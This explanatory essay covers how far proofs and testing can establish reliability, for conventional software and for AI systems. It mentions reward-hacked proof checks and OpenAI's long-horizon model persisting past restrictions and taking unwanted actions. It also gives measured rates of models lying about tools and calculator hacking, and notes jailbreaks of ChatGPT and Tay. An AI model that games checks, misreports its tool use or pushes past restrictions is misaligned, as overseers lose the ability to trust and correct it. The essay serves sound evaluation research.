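| System | Unverified code around the core | Specification or machine model | Verification tools | Verified logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
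| CompCert | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the distributed-system bugs were in the thin layer of code between the verified program and the operating system. Verdi's programmers assumed that each user request would arrive in one piece, and the server crashed when part of one came late. Verdi also deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data.

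One of the eight Verdi faults is harder to classify. A function that the tools had generated from verified code ran out of memory when a recovering server was more than 500,000 requests behind. Fonseca and colleagues count this fault among those in the surrounding layer, but the function did what the proof required. The proof did not model that kind of memory, much as the multiplication proof left out the 64-bit limit.

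IronFleet had no bugs in the surrounding layer, but its tools had a worse bug, which made the build software report that any program had passed if the prover crashed. The prover did fail to start, because the developers had packaged it with the wrong libraries.

IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once. The program checked for duplicates, but the researchers disabled the check by changing seven lines, and the modified program still passed verification. In a payment system, a fault like that could charge a customer twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug.

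The team searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for errors in the protocols themselves, but found none. In a year of bug reports for four unverified systems in real use, they counted 555 bugs, 12 of them in the protocols. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. Even so, the verified protocol logic could be wrong only if a programmer made a mistake and a fault in the specification or the tools hid that same mistake.

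Verification changes what is worth testing. When Paulson asked Gerwin Klein about seL4, Klein said its developers still test the parts that the proof assumes are correct, the kernel's speed, and whether the functions it offers to other programs are the ones people intended.

### Proofs written by AI

By 2026 AI models could write long proofs that a proof checker accepts. This greatly weakens the old objection that verification takes too much labour. De Millo and colleagues imagined a fanatic who might spend two or three years verifying one piece of software, only for somebody to change a line and make the proof useless. If a model can redo the proof after every change, it becomes practical for developers to verify programs that they would previously only have tested. Nobody has to trust the model, because the checker applies the same rules to every proof.

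If proofs took less work, it would also be easier to verify the programs people run and not just their designs. The core of Raft, a protocol for keeping copies of data consistent, has a formal specification, but programs that implement Raft still have bugs. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* observes that such code is only as sound as the assumptions of whoever wrote it, human or language model. Antithesis sells testing, so it has an interest in saying this, but the Verdi results also support it.

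If one model writes the program, the specification and the proof, the same misunderstanding can appear in all three, and the checker will accept the result. De Millo and colleagues warned that a proof is worth little unless people derive the program and the specification independently. In one of Chapar's examples, a programmer accidentally wrote a check that could never fail, because it repeated a condition the program had just tested. A model rewarded whenever the word "verified" appears could learn to write such checks, or to exploit a bug like IronFleet's. Fonseca and colleagues remark that the correctness of the tools matters even more when the programmer is an adversary.

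There are some ways to test a specification. The Fonseca team built a tool that deliberately damages a program and checks whether it still passes verification. If it does, the specification is probably missing something. They also recommend that people who did not write a specification try to prove consequences of it, since an absurd consequence reveals a mistake. AI can help with both, and may well suggest cases that people have forgotten. But someone who knows what the program is for still has to decide whether the specification requires the right behavior, because a proof checker would have accepted the hospital's dose calculator even though it was wrong for amputees.

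### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof from conventional software to the behaviour of advanced AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that tests cannot give enough assurance for dangerous systems. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of release.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes an approach that requires a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it does not. The AI can remain a black box, since the verifier can check each output before anyone acts on it.

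Engineers already do something like this for aircraft controllers and for robots that must avoid collisions. It is much harder for an AI that talks to the public. Under the proposal, the world model should cover all potential future effects relevant to safety, but nobody can list all of those for an open system. Dalrymple and colleagues also acknowledge that "harm" is vague, and that whether a piece of advice is harmful may depend on many kinds of facts about the world.

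Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that any such guarantee is about a simplified model. He compares it with the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had guarantees about its onboard software but none about the physical process of landing. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone must now show that the world model matches reality. He would prefer researchers to spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

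Supporters reply that a world model can be accurate without being exact. The essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that is true, engineers can rely on it without knowing the exact temperature. They can model people similarly, by allowing for a range of possible behavior and requiring the AI to be safe across all of it.

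This works well for temperatures, but the more possibilities a model allows for, the less anyone can prove with it. If the model for Thule had allowed for any object in the sky that might reflect radar, it would have included the moon, but then nobody could have proved that an alarm meant missiles. A chatbot that had to be safe for every possible user might have to refuse nearly every question about medicine.

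Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need an accurate model of the world, so accurate world models must be possible. This shows little about whether safety can be proved, because people might not be able to read the AI's model, and it would only have to be good enough for one plan to succeed, while a safety proof has to cover every way of failing. Their stronger argument is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and in theirs they are at least written down where others can examine them.

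They suggest including the model's own unreliability in the guarantee. Suppose the chance that the world model is wrong is at most ε at each step. If the AI provably meets its specification for n steps according to the model, it will meet it in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n.

If ε is one in 10,000, the guarantee is about 99% for 100 steps but less than 1% for 50,000. This is one reason supporters propose to verify AI systems for short periods, monitor them while they run, and switch to a simpler backup if events depart from the model. The proof cannot supply the value of ε, which people can estimate only by comparing the model with what actually happens.

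## How much testing a claim of reliability needs

People can learn many quantities only by watching what happens, including the chance that a world model is wrong and how often a finished program will fail in a hospital or an aircraft. Statisticians can calculate how long someone must watch to justify a given claim about failures, and for the strongest claims this is far longer than any project lasts.

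### Three divided by the failure rate

Software does not wear out, and a faulty program will usually fail every time it meets the same input in the same state. Its failures still look random because nobody knows when an input that triggers the fault will next arrive. Littlewood (2000) therefore argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that engineers need probabilities to describe the reliability of software, just as they do for hardware.

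Suppose that a system fails at a constant average rate of λ times per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is

e^(−λt).

A tester who wants to rule out a failure rate of λ runs the system for t hours and sees no failure. If the rate were really λ, she would have been this lucky with probability e^(−λt). To make that probability 5%, she needs

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

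After 3/λ hours of testing without a failure, a tester has 95% confidence that the failure rate is below λ per hour. This means that a system with a rate of λ or worse would have had at least a 95% chance of failing during the test. It does not mean that the system is 95% likely to be good enough, since that also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand. For 99% confidence, the tester needs 4.6/λ hours without a failure. If the system fails once, 95% confidence requires a total of about 4.7/λ hours.

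A common target for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. A plane has many critical systems, and for 95% confidence that just one of them meets the target, testers need 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take about 342,000 years on one machine, or 342 years on a thousand.

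The same rule works for an AI model if we count prompts instead of hours. If each prompt has a probability p of producing a harmful answer, the chance that n prompts produce none is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p therefore takes about 3/p prompts with no harmful answer. A developer who has run 3,000 prompts without a harmful answer can claim, at that confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

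If people then send the model a billion prompts, a rate just under 1 in 1,000 would mean almost a million harmful answers. Even after 3 million clean trials, a thousand harmful answers would still be possible. To support a claim that a billion uses will produce no more than one harmful answer on average, the developer would need 3 billion clean trials, three times the number of uses.

All these calculations assume that the testers notice every failure and that test inputs follow the same distribution as inputs in use. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the two distributions must be identical, not merely similar. They know of developers who simply "put in the numbers" from their operating records, and they think this generally does not work.

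### Why debugging does not shorten the wait

Developers usually test a program until it fails, repair the fault and test it again. They rarely run it for years without changing it, but they may hope that the record of improvement can replace some of that missing test time. A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to the lengthening gaps between failures and extends it to estimate how reliable the program has become.

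NASA researchers Butler and Finelli tried this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), using data from six experimental programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one bug, and on only 0.08% after they had removed six. But if an aircraft control program handles ten inputs a second and may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its failure probability per input must be no more than about 2.8 × 10^−15.

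If the experimental program kept improving at the same exponential rate, it would reach that level once the programmers had removed 23 bugs. But the 23rd bug would appear on only about one input in 10^14, so finding it would take roughly 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. This analysis favors the growth model, because Butler and Finelli assumed that it would fit perfectly in a region where nobody could check it.

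Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in records from the testing of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so programmers remove those early. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing one of them improves the program less. In data on some large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years of running.

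Repairs can also introduce new faults. Most growth models assume that every repair works, or that the bad ones average out. This is reasonable for a word processor, but a single bad repair to a safety system could make it far worse. According to Littlewood, the cautious course is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the failure-free time since the last change, which means the tester has to start the full 3/λ of failure-free testing again after each repair.

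### Programs that fail together

Hardware engineers make reliable machines from unreliable parts by duplicating the parts. The equivalent for software is *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote on every output. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and do so independently, then at least two of them fail together with probability of about

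3p² = 3 × (10^−6)² = 3 × 10^−12.

Testers could establish the one-in-a-million failure rate for each version with a few million trials, then calculate the failure rate for the versions combined. This would support an extremely strong claim with relatively little testing, but only if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

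Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127 tests, according to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed together.

Some of the students had made the same mistake. For example, more than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 180 degrees, not only if it is 0. Later theoretical work showed that programs can fail together even if their programmers have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails on an input, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so another program is more likely to fail on it too. Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied only one problem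 and that voting might still be worthwhile.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. It gave the original specification to 23 models from several companies and used three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. For 429 of a million inputs, at least two of these programs failed on the same input, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. A common mistake was to draw the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

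Voting still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per group. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. But about a third of the groups failed, averaging around 416 failures each, because many of the programs were wrong on the same inputs, and voting can't remove a mistake that most of the group makes. Voting is therefore a good way to improve a program but a poor basis for claiming extreme reliability.

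Testers also can't avoid the problem by measuring how often the versions fail together. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A tester who ran them for 100 years would probably see no joint failure. She might then conclude that the versions were independent and that the system would fail only about once in 3 billion hours, which is several hundred times too optimistic. To show that joint failures happen less than once in a billion hours, she would have to test for 3 billion hours, as she would with a single program.

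### What more modest claims can rest on

Many useful reliability claims are much weaker than one failure in a billion hours. The protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, only has to act when something else has gone wrong, so engineers state its reliability per demand. To be 99% confident that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, they need about 4,600 simulated demands without a failure, and for 1 in 10,000 they need about 46,000. Engineers can run statistical tests on this scale, and Littlewood reports that one took place at Sizewell after the system received its licence.

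Before licensing, the experts had to combine different kinds of evidence, including how the developers had worked, a large analysis of the code, and tests that did not represent real demands. They agreed that the evidence supported a figure of 1 in 1,000, but not the 1 in 10,000 originally required. A reassessment of the whole plant's safety showed that 1 in 1,000 was enough. This seems a sensible way to deal with the limit, since it is often easier to design a plant that tolerates a moderately reliable program than to show that the program is highly reliable.

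A backup can help too, if it is simple enough. Sizewell's main protection system has 100,000 lines of code, and behind it is a much simpler hard-wired one. Suppose that the main system fails on 1 demand in 10,000, and that engineers are 99% sure that the backup has no design fault at all. If these are independent, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most

10^−4 × 10^−2 = 10^−6.

This assumption differs from the one Knight and Leveson refuted. Whether the backup has a fault does not vary from one input to the next, so a difficult input cannot create the same dependence between the two systems. The 99% is still a judgement that somebody has to defend, but it is far easier to defend than a claim of one in a million.

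Fast automated testing also makes some strong reliability claims practical to test. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a simple test setup at a British defence laboratory that ran 320 cases per second on each processor core. At that rate, a 32-core machine would run 4.6 million cases in less than eight minutes. That is enough to support a failure rate below one in a million with 99% confidence, provided that the cases represent real use and the answers can be checked automatically.

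Ashmore also argues that a rough estimate is better than an overly optimistic one. When engineers calculate the risk of a whole system, they sometimes enter an absurdly low failure rate for the software, such as 10^−31. The software then appears to add almost no risk, so they work on improving some other part. An honest estimate of 1 in 100 might show that the software and its mechanical backup are the weak point.

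Butler and Finelli allow for such an exception when a system receives only one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. Testers could then demonstrate the one-in-a-billion target in about 16 months. A flight control program receives at least ten inputs a second, so testing it at that speed would be no faster than real use.

Bayesian methods let engineers include what they knew before the test. Littlewood and Strigini begin with an observer who considers every failure rate equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, her probability that the system will last another t hours is

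t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If an assessor knows only that a system has run without failure so far, she should give it a 50% chance of running for as long again without failing. After 1,000 failure-free hours, she should give it about one chance in 1,000 of lasting a million more.

An observer who has good reasons for confidence before testing can claim more than the test alone supports, but most of her confidence must come from those reasons. In one published example, an observer sees 1,000 hours without a failure and concludes that the system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that conclusion, she must have given it a 46% chance before the test began. A team's good record with earlier projects helps less than one might expect. If the team has succeeded eight times out of eight, and the observer knows nothing else about its methods, she should put the chance of a ninth success at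 (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%.

Extremely reliable software may still exist. Modern airliners have excellent records, which Littlewood accepts as evidence that competent engineers can judge such systems well. He also mentions the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed on its first flight although its engineers were no less competent. In both cases, people learned whether the engineers had judged correctly only after the systems were in use.

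### What the driverless miles establish

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the American research institute RAND, applies the same calculation to self-driving cars. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 3/λ, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance.

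Showing that a fleet is slightly better than human drivers takes far longer. Suppose its death rate is 20% lower. Over a distance in which human drivers would cause h deaths, the fleet causes about 0.8h, give or take √(0.8h). The usual threshold for 95% confidence requires the difference, 0.2h, to exceed 1.645 times that random variation. This means h must be about 54, which corresponds to about 5 billion miles.

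Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has now very nearly reached the first of these distances. Its cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver by its September 2026 update, as Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Waymo calculates that they were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82% according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Those two figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026, a gap too large for chance to explain.

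Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports that the company puts the reduction for serious injuries at 95%. This figure rests on far fewer events. EVwire's summary of data up to March 2026 gives a 94% reduction, or 45 fewer crashes over 220 million miles, so there were about three crashes where human drivers would have had 48. The difference is much too large to be luck, but with only three events the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82% to 99%.

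Deaths are even rarer. At the national rate for human drivers, only about three would occur in 271 million miles, so this distance is too short to show much about deaths alone, whatever the count.

The comparison also depends on the quality of the human benchmark. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer for Waymo, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is sceptical because crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than those for human drivers. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) also indicates that the result was different in Austin.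 But two separate analyses found large reductions, and a benchmark would have to be very inaccurate to account for all of an 82% reduction.

Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars have injured fewer people than human drivers would have in the same places. Waymo collected this evidence by driving on the road, so it could not have had it before deployment. The record also combines miles from a series of software versions. At the current 4 million miles a week, a single version would need well over a year to cover 275 million miles, so a company that updates its software more often than that never completes the test for any one version.

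### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

A pass or a fail gives a tester very little information. A bridge engineer can measure how far a beam bends under a load and estimate when it will break, but a tester of ordinary software usually has no comparable way to see a failure coming. Language models choose their words by probability, so when one refuses a dangerous request, a tester can often measure whether it had a one-in-a-million or a one-in-fifty chance of answering.

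Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to predict failures that have not yet happened. They call the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*, p. Most queries have a tiny p, and much of the danger comes from the few with the largest. The researchers aim to estimate the largest p among n queries after testing far fewer than n.

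They first convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and the like, suggests that the highest scores will often follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution. If S(ψ) is the fraction of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. The score that only one query in n exceeds is found by setting S to 1/n:

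Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

Jones and colleagues estimate a and b from the ten highest test scores, calculate Q(n) for a larger n, and convert the result back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the highest failure probability by a constant factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a failure probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If this pattern continues, the worst query in 10,000 will have a failure probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60. A tester who took one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no failures.

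The team tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models. They tested 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores, instead of only the highest, was too low 72% of the time.

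This improves on counting passes, and a developer could use it to learn that a model is likely to cause harm before it does. The 3/λ rule still holds, though. The method replaces most of the missing trials with the assumption that the tail continues in a straight line, much as a growth model assumes that debugging will keep improving reliability. Jones and colleagues checked this assumption for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test. They suggest that forecasting for billions of queries needs only slightly more extrapolation, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million, and nobody has checked the line that far.

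The method also works only if the failures leave some trace in the test scores. If a model misbehaves only in response to one particular phrase, and no test query comes close to that phrase, the scores will look normal.

Finally, Jones and colleagues assume that queries in testing and in use come from the same distribution, though they acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that users may find new uses for it. Even a change in the mix of queries can matter. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of an image classifier that is right about 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester whose thousand pictures are mostly cats will report 94% accuracy, while one whose pictures are mostly dogs will report 86%.

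## How conditions of use differ from conditions of testing

The tester whose pictures are mostly cats has the right animals in the wrong proportions, and she can correct for that. If she learns that a fraction m of the pictures in use show cats, she can expect an accuracy of

0.95m + 0.85(1 − m),

which is 90% for an even mix. But this does not help with rabbits if she never tested any. After release, a system meets inputs that no test included, and people also change what they do because they now have the system.

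### Inputs, users and neighbouring systems

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives several reasons why tests before release offer only a narrow view of an AI system. The data may shift, people may find new uses for the system, and they may change their behaviour in response to its outputs. The paper's example of an unintended use is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. Users coaxed it into posting racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

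People also adapt to systems that work well. Suppose pharmacists check every dose by hand while their hospital tries out a new calculator. After six months of correct doses, many of them will probably stop checking. The program and the patients haven't changed, but an error that a pharmacist would have caught during the trial will now reach a patient.

The systems around a program can change too, as the laboratories did when they adopted a new way of measuring creatinine. Companies that build products on somebody else's AI model face this regularly. Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, point out that the supplier may update the model after the company validates its product, so the company has to keep testing. They also doubt that any amount of good general performance can validate one business's system, because the supplier does not know that business's goals or surroundings.

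A system in use can spoil the data needed to check it. Suppose a program predicts which patients are about to get worse, and doctors treat those patients early. Many of them recover, so the program's correct warnings look like false alarms in the records. If developers retrain the program on those records, it may stop warning about the patients who need help. A test on older records would not reveal this problem, because the program had no effect on the patients in them.

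### Eight assumptions that agents strain

An *AI agent* pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as search engines and databases, so it can introduce several of these changes at once. Armed forces have begun to buy agents for command and control (directing forces in an operation). In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, which will scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised to test it rigorously.

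For *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), Richard, Frase and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions about the system under test that the practices depend on, and they argue that all eight hold less well for AI agents.

| What established tests assume | How an agent strains it |
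|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and try one case from each | It combines its tools into actions that nobody listed |
| Testers know the inputs in advance | It chooses which sources to consult while it runs |
| The set of connected tools and systems stays fixed | New tools, partners and helper agents join after certification |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Each step feeds the next, so small early differences grow |
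| Evidence stays good until somebody declares a change | Its memory alters its behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | It reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole | One agent's free-form output becomes another agent's input |
| A human operator can step in before harm occurs | It may act too fast, or on too many things, for anyone to follow |

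Richard and colleagues illustrate the first of these with an agent that proposes to move two military units. One is a maintenance unit, which would move between support areas. The other protects the main attacking force and would move an hour before the attack. Both proposals reassign a unit, so a tester might put them in the same class and try only the harmless one. The hospital's testers made a similar mistake if they classed the amputee with other sixty-year-olds.

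In another scenario, separate agents plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each plan may be sound, but if they assume different timelines, the combined plan will fail. Detecting this requires testing the agents together, but the results may vary so much between runs that they hide the effect being measured. Richard and colleagues cite a review of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, in which the reported effects of seven were smaller than the variation between runs.

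Changing objectives also make an agent's errors harder to recognize. An agent that reorders a campaign's priorities may be responding correctly to new intelligence or may have misunderstood the commander, and the new list can look the same in either case. Human approval does not show which is true, since officers may approve nearly every recommendation because the agent is reliable or out of habit.

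On this account, the weak point is the inference from test results to behaviour in the field, even if the tests are good and the results accurate. An agent can therefore meet every formal testing requirement without anyone having good grounds to rely on it. Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrower claims, such as that an agent is fit for one clearly defined role.

Most of this is reasoning rather than evidence. Richard and colleagues ran no tests, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may already deal with some of the problems. Some of the assumptions also depend on design choices. If a developer erases an agent's memory after every task and freezes its list of tools, the connections stay fixed and test evidence stays valid for longer. But an agent that forgets everything at the end of a watch is much less useful to the officer taking over. Developers have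 less room to restrict an agent's choice of actions, since that freedom is most of what makes it an agent.

### Failures that appear in longer runs

The chance of an error grows with the number of steps in a task, as it does with the number of components in a program in Dijkstra's estimate. In Benthall and Clark's example, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time gets four in a row right about 66% of the time.

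That figure assumes that errors are independent. The true figure could be higher or lower, because an agent may notice a mistake and correct it, or it may base the next fifty steps on it. Testers cannot work out the true figure from single steps, so they have to run the whole task. With long tasks, they can run fewer trials in the same time.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. While a limited number of staff used it under monitoring, it took unwanted actions of kinds that the company's evaluations had missed. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, so a longer run gave it more opportunities to do something its user had not wanted.

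In some cases each action looked acceptable on its own, and only the whole sequence showed what the actions were leading to. Safety controls that judge one action at a time are poorly suited to catching this. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, which a short test is unlikely to reveal.

OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, trained the model further and added a monitor that reviews the whole run. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious problem in the first several weeks.

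This is OpenAI's account of its own model, and it does not include how often the failures occurred. But the company had little reason to invent gaps in its own testing, so the main point is credible. The new evaluations will help with the failures that staff happened to see, but they are weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

### Forecasting by replaying conversations

An obvious way to make tests more like use is to take them from use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a June 2026 paper from OpenAI, try this with a method they call *deployment simulation*. It works as follows:

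1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Have a grading model, with fixed instructions, count each known kind of misbehaviour, and use the rates as forecasts.
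5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates with the forecasts.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4 they forecast the rates of 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results. They registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out. They then improved the method and registered new forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes. They made the forecasts for earlier models in retrospect.

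OpenAI's usual tests for harmful content consist of *challenging prompts*, real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared these tests with deployment simulation over three releases. In 13 cases, the rate of one kind of harmful content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction in 12 of these cases, and the challenging prompts in 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score on the prompts, so they could not predict a direction. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, deployment simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times.

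The simulation therefore seems clearly better at predicting large changes, though 13 cases are not many. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of each group of ordinary evaluations.

A forecaster can also assume that every rate will stay the same, which takes no effort. Deployment simulation did no better than this assumption overall. For GPT-5.4, it scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts from Williams and colleagues, in cases per 100,000 replies. In *calculator hacking*, the model uses the browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web.

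| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple, which a forecast of no change would have missed. It also predicted that calculator hacking would fall steeply, but the rate more than tripled. That prediction was too low by a factor of 21, whereas a forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of about three.

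Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of no change on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9. This comparison slightly favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on behaviours that the researchers picked out because they had changed, and nobody knows beforehand which those will be. Still, a forecast of no change can never predict a new problem, so a method that predicts most of the large changes is useful.

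OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across the releases. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

### Why the forecasts went wrong

The forecasts could be wrong because people wrote different things to the new model, or because the replay did not reproduce the conditions in which ChatGPT really runs. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after its release. The error then splits into two factors:

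forecast / real rate = (replay on GPT-5.2's conversations / replay on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (replay on GPT-5.4's conversations / real rate).

In the first fraction, the model and the replay conditions are the same, so it measures the effect of the different conversations. In the second, the model and the source of the conversations are the same, so it measures the difference between the replay and the real service.

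The largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay and real conditions. If the replay had reproduced the real conditions perfectly, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, these differences must therefore account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating the replies through different software from the real service, which they have since corrected. Calculator hacking requires a browser, so it may be especially sensitive to such differences.

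Williams and colleagues find this encouraging, because engineers can repair a replay more easily than they can predict what people will write. It is also rather alarming that the same model, answering conversations from the same source, misbehaved at least eight times as often in ChatGPT as in a careful imitation of it. Few testers have an imitation that good, and nobody would have known that this one was misleading without the rates from real use.

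The replay has improved since then. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the method experimental and warned of sometimes significant biases. By July, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations gave rates that differed from the real ones by a median factor of only 1.2. That figure measures how accurate the replay is, not how accurate forecasts for a new model are. OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the method too much in the meantime. It is hard to build up a track record for a method that keeps changing, as it is for a program that developers repair after every failure.

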